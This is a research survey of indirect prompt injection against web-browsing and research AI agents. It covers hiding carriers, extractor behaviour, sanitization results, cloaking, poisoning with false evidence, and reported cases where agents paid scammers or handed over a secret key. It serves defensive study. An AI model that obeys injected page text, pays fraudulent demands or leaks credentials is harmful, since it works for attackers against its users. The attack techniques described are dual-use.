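Google reported in April 2026 on its own search of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages. It searched for phrases typical of injections, used its Gemini model to judge whether each one was out of place in the document, and had people review the results. Like the academic team, it found that most matches were educational material. The real injections were mainly pranks, advice to AI summarizers, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but with simple methods that Google considered unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The report gives no totals and does not break the injections down by carrier.

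Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied malicious sites in the company's telemetry. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam page for "military glasses" with a hidden instruction for an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. The group knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer.

Unit 42 also counted how attackers delivered their payloads. According to trackr.live, 37.8% used visible plain text, 19.8% used HTML attributes and 16.9% used style rules that hide text. HEAL Security, a news service that summarized the research, adds that the visible text was in page footers. But trackr.live doesn't mention footers when it quotes the same figure, so the 37.8% is weak evidence that attackers favour them. If HEAL Security is right, extraction could have removed more than a third of these payloads. In the academic count,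 almost no visible injections were in footers, but that sample is very different, since it consists mostly of site owners' messages to bots, while Unit 42's covers malicious sites.

Two other companies found attempts to steal money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes ten payloads that Forcepoint found on live sites. One contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money, though Forcepoint did not show that any agent had made the payment.

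*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two live campaigns that the security company Zscaler tested on its own agent. One used a fake documentation site for a Python library and instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one. Both campaigns hid their instructions in off-screen text or JSON-LD and manipulated search results so that agents would find the sites.

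Zscaler ran its agent with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison. Flattening would normally have removed the JSON-LD but kept the off-screen text.

### Crude injections and targeted attackers

The web-scale counts estimate *p*, the share of payloads in each carrier in the formula for the attack success rate, for injections that an agent meets by chance. Most of these injections are crude, and many are old. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for earlier copies of the affected pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year before, 66% already contained an injection. The people who wrote these injections have had little reason to adapt them to how agents process pages.

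A targeted attacker, such as someone who wants a shopping agent to make a payment, can find out how the agent reads pages, test payloads against the same extractor and choose a carrier that gets through. They may also avoid the phrases that researchers search for. According to trackr.live, 85.2% of the attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards in Unit 42's data relied on social engineering, such as a false claim of authority or a fake security notice, rather than the blunt commands that make up most phrase lists.

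Counting injections also gives a working payment scam on one page far less weight than a prank repeated on a thousand pages. The Python campaign would add almost nothing to a table of carriers, yet it got four models to pay. Its operators controlled the whole site and were already using it to try to deceive human programmers. If agents stopped reading off-screen text and JSON-LD, the operators could put the demand for a licence key in the visible documentation, where an extractor would treat it as part of the article.

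## Does extraction remove text that people cannot see?

Visitors cannot see most of the injections in the HTML elements of public pages. An extractor that removed hidden text would therefore stop many injections, even those inside an article. But most extractors remove hidden text only by accident. They drop developer comments and image descriptions because HTML stores these apart from the page's running text. A sentence hidden by a style rule is still part of the running text, so it usually gets through.

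### Parsing without styles

In the HTML, the white-on-white line in the hiking club's news is a paragraph like the ones around it, and only a style rule makes it white. That rule can be in the paragraph's own tag (an inline style), in a stylesheet that applies to every element with a certain class name, or in a script that changes the style after the page loads. A browser combines all of these to compute each element's final style.

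An extractor usually has only the HTML. It can detect an inline style if its developers wrote a check for one, but a stylesheet leaves only a class name in the paragraph, and the site can choose that name freely. The features that extractors measure favor keeping the white line, since it has the length, commas and function words of normal prose. In Readability, the line also adds points to the element that contains the article.

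*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of this. On 15 September 2026, Saxton put six instructions into a fake council page about bin collections and had a home-built system of AI agents read it.

| Where the instruction was | Reached the model? |
|---|---|
| Comment in the HTML | no |
| Image description | no |
| Block switched off with the style display:none | yes |
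| White text on a white background | yes |
| One-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers | yes |
| Visible note to AI assistants | yes |

The four instructions that survived extraction reached the model as ordinary page text, like the collection days. Saxton asked about the bins by phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the model answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. In the ASR formula, the survival rate was four in six and the compliance rate was zero, though this was a test of only one page.

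Hidden text also reaches commercial products. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test in which twelve consumer assistants were given the address of a review of invented earbuds, with an instruction placed outside the visible area of the page. Nine fetched the page, according to the server log. Mistral's assistant obeyed the instruction, and Claude, Grok and Kimi pointed it out to the user, so the off-screen text reached at least four of the nine. The other five may have filtered it out or ignored it. All but one of the assistants were tested only once.

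### Which hiding methods survive

The table sorts the methods by what a typical extractor does with them.

| Hiding method | Typical result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, scripts and metadata | dropped | they are not running text, or the extractor deletes their tags |
| Attributes, such as image descriptions and screen-reader labels | mostly dropped | the words are inside the tag |
| Elements switched off by a style | kept, unless the extractor checks for this | the words are running text |
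| Text in the colour of its background | kept | the HTML parser does not compare colours |
| Tiny, transparent, covered or off-screen text | mostly kept | size and position depend on styles and layout |
| Invisible Unicode characters | often kept | they are part of the text itself |

The first two rows hold only if the content passes through an HTML parser. Coding agents can receive discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as raw Markdown, which includes HTML comments that the website never displays. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports hidden text, almost all of it in HTML comments, in 4.9 million of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments (3.4%). This figure covers hidden text of any kind, much of which may not be addressed to an agent.

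The text extracted from files that an agent downloads can also differ from what a person sees. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tests ten tools that extract text from Office documents. One of them, markitdown, passes on nine kinds of text that a reader would not see, including hidden slides, speaker notes and text placed beyond the slide's edge. Two others, python-docx and unstructured, lose six kinds that a reader would see, such as footnotes and text boxes.

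### Extractors that check for hidden elements

Saxton writes that hidden text got through every extractor in an earlier round of tests, but does not name the extractors. The claim is too broad if it means all extractors, because Readability removes some hidden text. Before scoring any paragraphs, it deletes each element whose inline style sets "display" to "none" or "visibility" to "hidden". It also deletes elements with the "hidden" attribute and most of those with "aria-hidden", which makes screen readers skip an element. Readability repeats this check whenever it retries with a less aggressive cleanup, so a retry does not bring these elements back.

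On Saxton's page, Readability would probably have removed the one-pixel element because of its screen-reader marking, and also the switched-off block if that block's style was inline. The white text would have stayed because Readability doesn't check colour, transparency, size or position. It also misses anything that a stylesheet hides.

On a server, Readability needs a separate library such as jsdom to build the DOM, according to Mozilla. Running it in a browser makes the final styles available but does not fix this problem, because Readability's check still looks only at the inline style. Readability also strips inline styles from the article it returns, so white text comes out with no trace of its colour. A developer who wants to sanitize the page therefore has to do it before extraction.

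According to its source code, the Rust extractor *decruft 0.1.4* also removes elements with an inline opacity of zero and elements whose class name is "hidden". An attacker who controls the markup can avoid the class check by choosing another name. Resiliparse also removes some invisible elements. The models in Dripper and MinerU-HTML cannot use inline styles to detect hidden text, because they are given a simplified copy of the page that omits those styles.

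Readability checks for only a small share of the hiding methods in use. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,703 hidden injections in HTML elements, of which only 281 used the display or visibility settings. Readability's style check could therefore remove at most about a tenth of the injections, and fewer if the site set the style in a stylesheet.

The check can also remove text that people can see. The University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques* lists aria-hidden text as present on the screen and absent only from the accessibility tree. Sites use the attribute for decoration or for duplicates of other text. Readability makes an exception for one such case to keep formulas on Wikipedia.

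### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some invisible characters. An attacker can use them to hide an instruction in an ordinary sentence. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of whether models follow such instructions, uses two codes. One turns each letter into eight invisible characters. The other turns each letter into a single invisible character, which models' tokenizers keep as a distinct token.

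This method needs no control over a page's markup, so a commenter can use it too. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 130 invisible characters in posts and articles on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. All 130 remained in the pages' source code on all four sites, although some were in an altered form. Only 20 of the same characters survived text extraction from a PDF.

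Main-content extraction isn't designed to remove zero-width characters from paragraphs it keeps, but a separate cleaning step can easily do so. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, reports that such a step exactly restored 97% of the documents that had zero-width characters inserted. Some languages and emoji need a few of these characters, so deleting all of them can damage legitimate text. Still, inserting them is one of the easiest hiding methods to undo without a browser.

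### Full HTML and visible text

If hidden carriers matter, a model should follow fewer injections when it receives a page's visible text instead of its HTML. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) came close to testing this. They built 141 pairs of web pages, each with a clean page and a page containing an injection, and randomly assigned each injection to one of eight hidden carriers. They loaded the pages in a browser, saved both the full HTML and the visible text, and asked two models for a one-paragraph summary.

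Llama 4 Scout followed 41 of 140 injections (29%) and Gemma 9B followed 22 (16%). Verma and Yadav judged success by reading the summaries, and a change of tone alone could count as a success. They gave the models both the HTML and the visible text and report one combined result, so their study does not directly measure the difference between the two. The number of successes for each carrier allows a rough estimate of that difference.

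| Carrier | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B | In the visible text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata tag | 17 | 6 | no |
| Comment in the HTML | 12 | 7 | no |
| Script tag | 2 | 0 | no |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 | probably |
| Switched-off block, image description, screen-reader label, encoded attribute | 0 | 0 | no |

The standard browser function for reading a page's text omits elements that are set not to display but keeps transparent ones. If Verma and Yadav used it, giving the models only visible text would have prevented 31 of the 41 successful attacks on Llama and 13 of the 22 on Gemma. Flattening would have prevented the same attacks, because they were all in metadata, comments and scripts. Flattening and most extractors would have kept the transparent text.

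The zeros in the last row are harder to explain, since the HTML did contain those injections. The samples were small, with about 17 pages per carrier on average, and the models may treat some carriers as less relevant to a summary. Either way, an injection that reaches the model does not always succeed.

### What sanitization adds

Guo and Wei (2026) measured the effect of sanitization in a larger experiment. Their paper, *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, presents OpenRAG-Soc, a benchmark for systems that answer questions from an index of web pages. Such a system splits the pages into passages, retrieves those that best match a question (five by default) and gives them to a model. The benchmark has 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with injections in five carriers. About half the pages are visible variants, and the rest are hidden or off-screen variants.

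Guo and Wei tested three defences:

- Sanitization uses a standard program, DOMPurify, to remove hidden or off-screen elements and risky attributes.
- Unicode normalization deletes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters with the usual ones.
- The citation rule requires every sentence of the answer to cite a retrieved passage, and the model has to rewrite any sentence that doesn't.

The table gives the ASR, here the share of questions for which the model followed an injected instruction.

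| Carrier | Pages | No defence | Sanitization | Normalization | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stretches of text | 1,330 | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 1,280 | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 1,280 | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels | 980 | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 1,330 | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
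| Average of the five | 6,200 | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each cleaning step reduces the carriers it targets and has almost no effect on the rest. Sanitization cuts the first three carriers by more than half but misses zero-width characters, which normalization cuts by two-thirds. Neither does much about screen-reader labels. The 12.3% that remains for hidden text after sanitization is surprising, though some of it may come from the visible variants, which a sanitizer keeps by design.

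Cleaning explains only part of the drop to 4.7% with all three defences. If each of the two cleaning steps kept the effect it had on its own, together they would bring the average down to about 10%. The citation rule, which acts on the model's answer, probably accounts for most of the remaining drop. In every setting, including the one without defences, the prompt also told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text. About half of the attacks that still succeeded after the defences used visible instructions in the body text.

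OpenRAG-Soc does not include a main-content extractor, but its figures can be used to estimate what one might achieve. If an extractor dropped all image descriptions and screen-reader labels and passed the other three carriers unchanged, the average ASR would fall from 24.9% to about 17.5%. That is a smaller reduction than sanitization gave, and on these pages it would come from discarding attributes, which flattening also does.

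Guo and Wei also tested the defences on 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forum pages, first with the original payloads and then with adaptive ones.

| Defence | Original payloads | Adaptive payloads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Normalization | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitization | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All three | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The adaptive payloads succeeded more often in every row, but sanitization still prevented 45% of the successes, compared with 47% before the adaptation. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the adaptation seems to have been in the payloads' wording, which makes little difference to a program that deletes hidden elements. An attacker who knew about the sanitizer would more likely change the carrier, for example by using zero-width characters or visible text.

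The models were Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, all from 2023 or 2024 and mostly small. Current models may follow far fewer of these instructions, so the ASR figures are a poor guide to today's risk. The comparison between carriers should be more reliable because it depends mainly on what the cleaning removes. Sanitization added only 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalization added 5. With cleaning, the share of questions the system could answer fell by only about two percentage points.

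### Comparing the text with the rendered page

A tool that runs a browser can find hidden text more directly. Agents that use the accessibility tree automatically avoid some hidden text, because the tree leaves out elements whose styles tell the browser not to show them. But the tree keeps white text on a white background, and it generally keeps off-screen text, which many sites use to give screen-reader users extra information.

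One approach is to check each element's final style against a list of rules. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a Chrome extension whose first stage does this, blocking a page if any text is almost fully transparent or has a font size near zero. The check takes about 0.06 milliseconds, excluding page loading time. In a test with 1,000 samples, including 240 hidden-text attacks, this stage stopped only 89. Some of the hidden-text attacks placed text behind other elements, which neither rule would detect, and the prototype does not measure colour contrast.

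Lan and Kaul then tried 300 attacks by an adversary who knew how the system worked. The first stage stopped none of them, partly because some did not depend on hidden text. Later stages, which judged the text's meaning and restricted the agent's actions, stopped all but two.

The other approach makes no assumptions about how an attacker hides text. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that compares a document's text with a picture of the document:

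1. It splits the document into blocks and looks for wording similar to ten phrases typical of hidden prompts.
2. For each suspicious block, it finds the area that the block occupies on the rendered page and cuts out that part of the image.
3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text from images, on the cut-out.
4. It reports suspicious words that are in the block but missing from the image.

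White, tiny, covered and off-screen text all fail this comparison for the same reason, as does text in a manipulated font, where the characters in the file differ from the shapes on the screen. Murray tested nine hiding methods in 26 artificial documents, and the tool detected every one. It also flagged all 113 real documents with a hidden prompt and none of the six in which the prompt was visible. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference (0.092%), all due to OCR errors.

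These results are less reassuring for web agents. Murray found most of the real documents by searching for phrases much like those in the tool's list, which favours the tool. The list mainly covers reviewing papers and hiring candidates, so an instruction to make a payment might never reach the OCR step. The false-alarm rate comes from PDFs of papers, while web pages have more movement, overlapping elements and legitimate hidden text. The tool may also mark only part of a prompt it detects, so deleting the marked words could leave the rest in place.

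OCR can also read text that a person would miss, such as text one shade away from white, and the comparison would then treat that text as visible. Murray's tool blurs low-contrast areas first to reduce this problem.

The main obstacle to using the tool is its slowness. On a 2021 laptop, it took 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the real-world set, while Guo and Wei's system answered a whole question in about one second. A developer could run the comparison only in risky cases, such as on pages that an agent reads before it spends money.

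### Text that only agents receive

Both approaches check the copy of the page that the agent received. They cannot help if the site sends agents a different page, because the extra text can be visible in that copy and still never reach a person. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) looked for this practice on 4,705 popular sites by requesting the same pages both as an ordinary browser and under the names of AI agents.

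Only four sites sent the agents text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. Two sent documentation for coding agents, and one sent an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent text sponsored by a bank.

An agent could detect such text by fetching each page a second time as a browser and comparing the copies. However, pages also differ between visits as adverts and headlines change, and a simple comparison wrongly flagged 7.2% of sites. Chen, Chen and Karray reduced this to below 1% by fetching the browser's version three times to measure how much each page normally varied. An agent using this method would need to make several extra requests for every page it reads.

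## What happens when the attacker writes in the main content?

The main objection to extraction as a defence is that an agent that discards boilerplate and hidden text still reads the visible article. If extractors keep whatever looks like main content, and many attackers can write text that looks like main content, then even an extractor that works perfectly will deliver a payload placed in that text to the model.

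The first premise is true because extractors select text by features such as length, links and tags, which can be the same for an instruction as for any other sentence. The second premise is true of only some attackers. The objection also assumes that attackers lose little by moving their payloads to where people can see them. How much they lose depends on what the payload says and who else will read it.

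### Which attackers can reach the main content?

The second premise is true for a page's owner, because the owner writes the article. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also treats a hacker who has taken over a site as an owner, since the hacker has the same control.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) lists comments, form fields, profile pages and messages as places where an attacker with only an ordinary user account can plant an injection. Whether these count as main content depends on the page. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes an injection in the address field of an event invitation. People visit that page partly for the address, so a good extractor should keep it.

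Advertisers mostly can't write in a page's own text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined adverts that ad networks place automatically and found about 1.06 million advertising slots in the HTML of 330,567 pages. Of these, 93% were empty placeholders for a script to fill later, and none contained a text advert. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser. About three-quarters of the slots filled with an iframe from another site, whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text, but it was all either Google's suggested topics or stray code.

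An agent that reads the contents of frames, which Playwright's snapshots include, can still receive these adverts. The count also leaves out adverts that publishers place themselves, such as sponsored articles. An extractor treats a sponsored article as main content, but the sponsor needs the publisher's consent to place it.

### Comments below an article

Reader comments are a borderline case, and Graf and colleagues measured how often they survive extraction. They wanted to know whether strangers could slip text into the data that companies use to train language models. Their experiment had four steps:

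1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.
2. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced existing comments with their own. These were short question-and-answer texts, averaging 37.5 words.
3. They extracted the text with Resiliparse, and 71.9% of the injected comments survived.
4. They applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Only 5.5% of the pages that still contained an injected comment passed.

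The relevant result for agents is the 71.9%, which estimates the survival rate *s* for one carrier and one extractor. The rate would probably be lower with Readability, which usually removes comments. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, the chance that an attempt on a random page would put a comment into the training data. This figure doesn't apply to agents because the filters in the fourth step discard whole pages, for example because they are not in English or are badly written, whereas an agent reads the page its user needs.

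The experiment did not test whether a model would obey instructions in a comment, since the texts contained claims and no commands. It also did not test whether an attacker could get a comment past spam filters and moderators. Many sites make posting easy, though. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comments, 23% had a form that did not require an account.

Graf and colleagues suggest that extractors could recognize comment sections and either delete them or filter them separately. This would work well for comments under a news article, but on a forum, deleting them would remove the content the agent needs.

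### Pages that consist of user text

Agents often use pages where anyone can post. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. They gave three open systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing a restaurant. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from user-generated content platforms like Reddit, YouTube and Facebook.

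The same few pages kept appearing across different questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube page for 11 product-comparison questions. An attacker who comments on one popular page can therefore get text into the answers to many questions without knowing what users will ask.

To test this without posting anything online, the team intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation for an invented product or business, with no command in it. In the first experiment, they added about 13 words to one page's search snippet. When the search returned that page, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name, depending on the system. Across all questions, including those where the search did not return the page, the share was 22% to 37%.

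The text used in the second experiment is closer to what an extractor would pass on. The team added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, three per topic. The added text made up at most 4% of what the systems retrieved, but when they retrieved a targeted thread, 30% to 53% of the reports mentioned the invented name. None of the three systems filtered text within a page. A main-content extractor would probably not have changed these results, because a reply in a discussion thread is main content.

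All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so current products may be harder to fool. Those products also differ in how much they rely on user posts, which made up 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent.

The first experiment also shows a way around extraction. Reddit blocks simple page requests, so the systems relied on the search engine's snippets. An agent that answers from snippets uses text that its own extractor never processed.

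### Steering the extractor

Most extractors are free to download, so an attacker can run them on a draft page and see what text they keep.

An attacker who owns the page has the most influence. The owner can write the payload into the article, and can also shape the markup so that the extractor selects a part of the page that visitors wouldn't regard as the article. In Readability, the owner does this by making a secondary block score higher than the legitimate text, which the extractor may then drop. Owners can also exploit the looser fallback rules in Readability and Trafilatura.

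A contributor seems to have much less influence, at least with Resiliparse. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write comments with a given false message, run them through extraction and the training filters, and use the results to improve the next version. The comments' survival rate did not rise significantly over successive rounds. However, the test combined extraction with later filters, so it doesn't isolate the extractor's effect.

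### Sending agents a different page

A site owner can also avoid choosing between hidden and visible text by sending a hostile page to agents and a normal one to people. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes this attack. The server recognizes an agent, for example, by the name in its request, its network address or traces of the software that drives its browser.

In Zychlinski's test, a documentation site required visiting agents to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The agent built into Cursor, a code editor, complied when run on each of the three models tested, all from 2025. This requirement was the main content of the page the agent received, so neither an extractor nor a check for hidden text would have removed it.

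Popular sites seem to rarely serve text for AI systems that browsers do not receive. Chen, Chen and Karray found only four sites that did. They also tested a visitor calling itself ChatGPT's page reader, which received the same page as a browser on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. A bot with an unknown name also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, so most alterations had little to do with AI.

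Advertisers can also reach the main content. In one of the four cases, the news publisher's main content included the bank's sponsored text, which every AI visitor received but Google's search crawler did not.

These figures are weak evidence about hostile sites. The main sample came from the 10,000 most popular domains, which would not include a scam site set up last week. The team also could not send requests from the AI companies' network addresses, so it could have missed pages shown only to those addresses.

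A site can also mislead an agent by leaving out text, such as a warning, and an extractor can't restore what the server didn't send. Chen, Chen and Karray had six models answer questions from the altered pages and from the browser's copies. Where the agent's copy was shorter, the share of pages with important differences in the answers was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than for two ordinary browser visits.

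### False facts and slanted advice

The injections in earlier sections were mostly commands, but an attacker who wants an agent to recommend a product can instead claim that the product is good. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced either the top one or the top three of up to ten search results with planted pages. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the attacker's product or service.

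| Attack | Planted results | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 1 | 0.3% |
| False evidence in the same hidden places | 1 | 2.4% |
| False claim in the search snippet only | 1 | 1.2% |
| Page that imitates an official or academic source | 1 | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent sources that agree | 3 | 24.8% |
| Imitation authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 3 | 37.2% |

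The first two rows use the same carriers, so the difference between them comes from the wording. On the most vulnerable model, Gemini 3 Flash, false evidence succeeded in 18.2% of cases and instructions in 2.3%. Safety training teaches models to recognize instructions in web pages, but false evidence contains no instructions for them to refuse.

Extraction can remove many of the hidden elements that carry instructions, but the hidden attacks rarely worked anyway. The successful attacks used ordinary page text, which an extractor is supposed to keep. The experiment assumes that the attacker can get pages into the top search results, which may be difficult for competitive topics. It also measured only recommendations, so it does not show that hidden instructions are harmless to an agent that can send email or spend money.

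Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's choice in 31.4% of attacks overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Claude often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated and used the other pages to answer. But in a separate test with no attack, it also rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent program, or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. Attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded only 0.8% of the time in the main experiment, yet it recommended invented add-ons for agents in 17 of 18 cases, so a model that resists false claims about one kind of product may accept them about another.

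Long research tasks seem to make the problem worse. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one misleading document to the material available to research agents. An average of 54.7% of reports then reached the false conclusion, compared with none without the document. The documents contained no instructions, and most of the experiments used a version written like an academic paper from a respected institution.

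A filter that looks only at the page can't easily catch such text, because a false sentence can have the same length, style and vocabulary as a true one. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors based on how predictable a text is to a language model. Such detectors can catch payloads made of odd strings of characters, but the planted recommendations were slightly more fluent than real posts, so a filter that removed unusual text would have discarded the real posts first.

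Having a model rewrite the page doesn't solve the problem either. Graf and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages that contained planted text. Claims that one company was better than its rival survived in 65% of pages, compared with only about 1% for random characters and word-for-word repetitions. A page reader that generates its own text may therefore remove strange payloads and still repeat a false claim.

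An informal test on one website suggests the same. In *How I Rickrolled an AI*, a blogger describes filling a page with more than 30 tricks, including fake system commands. ChatGPT identified them as a test of AI systems. Off-screen paragraphs about an invented historian worked better on another summarizer, tldrthis.com, which presented the historian's theory as real scholarship.

Checking claims against other sources can expose a misleading document. Zhu and colleagues kept a misleading document only if five models, each with access to a search engine, all judged it misleading. The information needed to reject the documents was therefore available online, but the research agents often didn't look for it. When Zhu and colleagues instructed the agents to verify evidence, or had another agent check the finished report, false conclusions became less common but did not disappear.

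### What attackers lose by writing in the open

The usual reply to the objection is that visitors and moderators can see a payload in the article, and that attackers who control only a banner or a widget can't put one there. If enough attackers give up as a result, extraction still helps.

The invented example from the first section had 80 payloads in boilerplate and 20 in main content, and two of them succeeded without extraction. If attackers move all 80 into the main content, extraction prevents only 5% of the successes. If they move 40 and abandon the other 40, 60 payloads are left, 57 survive extraction and about 1.1 succeed, so extraction prevents 43%.

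Even an attacker who controls the whole page may need to hide an injection from human visitors. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) studied injections on phishing sites aimed at models that check for fraud, including false claims that the site is a training exercise. Victims who noticed such a claim might not enter their passwords, so the attacker has to hide it or put it somewhere people rarely look, such as the footer. An extractor removes the footer, and moving the claim into the main text could ruin the fraud. But the attacker can avoid this problem by sending the checking model a different page from the one victims see.

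Attacks on GitHub offer some evidence of how much attackers value secrecy, because anyone with an account can post visible text there that a project's agents will read. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* identifies 43 attacks in hidden parts of issues and pull requests, about one per 3.3 million items examined. More than half targeted agents run by the project's own maintainers. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had probably studied the project's setup.

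The researchers replayed these attacks on five models. One small model followed 19% of them, and none of the models followed any once the HTML comments were removed. To get past this simple filter, the attackers would have had to put their commands where the maintainers could see them.

The study looked for hidden text, so it can't show how many attackers already put their instructions in visible text. A preliminary search of one month of GitHub posts, including visible text, gives a rough idea. It looked for typical injection phrases and, after the researchers excluded review tools and repository owners, found 123 candidates. Of these, 116 were false alarms and at most seven were real, though the search would miss attacks that used different phrases.

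It is less clear how well moderators and readers catch visible payloads. Moderators notice some attempts. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their forums, and they changed their practices. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted posts stay online, and they mention that one editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went undetected for over a decade.

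Being visible to human readers also deters some attacks more than others. A command addressed to an AI agent looks out of place in a product review, and any reader can report it. Readers are less likely to report a false recommendation, because it looks like any other review and they would have to know it was false. Its author may also want people to believe it.

Some businesses already publish text meant to influence models. Chen, Chen and Karray found an llms.txt file on 17% of the domains they checked. On about 70 sites, the file contained requests for models about how to describe the site, which pages to prefer over other sources or which products to recommend. In a test with 118 questions, these requests produced a 6.9-percentage-point increase in the share of answers that followed them. Warning the models that the text was untrusted only reduced the increase to 6.7 points.

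## Does plain text make the surviving injections more effective?

Extraction can also change how a model treats the injections that survive it. In the HTML of the hiking club's page, a tag makes the injected line white on a white background. A model reading the HTML can notice this and distrust the line. Flattening deletes the tag, so the line looks like any other sentence about the footbridge. If this makes the model more likely to obey the line, the compliance rate *k* in the ASR formula goes up.

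Flattening a page to plain text can make an injection more effective only if the injected text survives. Developer comments and metadata are usually removed altogether, so losing their tags doesn't matter. Surviving text mostly loses styles, such as a font colour that matches the background or a one-pixel font, and the class names that mark a passage as a comment or an advert. If a separate stylesheet hides the text, the HTML may contain no sign of this even before flattening.

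### The same injections in four forms

The main evidence comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who tested 100 of the injections they had collected, each worded differently and on its original page. They gave every page to 13 models as plain text, HTML, the raw response with its headers, and a Playwright snapshot, and asked for a summary each time, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read every answer and counted an injection as successful if the model followed it instead of summarizing the page.

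The paper gives percentages for each form and totals of 81 successes and 654 errors. Together these yield the counts in the table.

| Form | Runs | Errors | Successes | Share of all runs | Share of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1,300 | 9 (0.7%) | 51 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| HTML | 1,300 | 264 (20.3%) | 14 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1,300 | 46 (3.5%) | 14 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 1,300 | 335 (25.8%) | 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

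Khodayari and colleagues warn against reading the low injection success rates on HTML and raw responses as resistance, because many of those runs failed when the page overflowed the context window. But leaving out the failed runs hardly changes the comparison. HTML would match plain text only if the injection had succeeded in 37 of the 264 failed HTML runs, or 14%, which is about ten times the rate in the HTML runs that finished. Snapshot runs rarely failed, and their injection success rate is also far below that of plain text.

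However, the errors were most common in small models, which were also the most likely to obey injections. The three smallest, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 24 of 300 injections in plain text (8.0%) and 26 of 900 in the other forms. Even if all 195 of their errors occurred in the other forms, these models would have obeyed in only 3.7% of their completed runs on those forms, less than half the plain-text rate.

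The contrast is sharper for the ten larger models, which followed the injected instructions in 27 of 1,000 runs on plain text and only 4 of 3,000 on everything else. Injections succeeded five times against the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, apparently always on plain text. These numbers are small, and since every model read the same 100 injections, a few effective ones could account for many of the successes.

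### Why the cause is uncertain

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the gap to the lost signs. Plain text did worse in their experiment, but the four forms differ in several other ways, so the experiment can't show that the lost signs were the reason.

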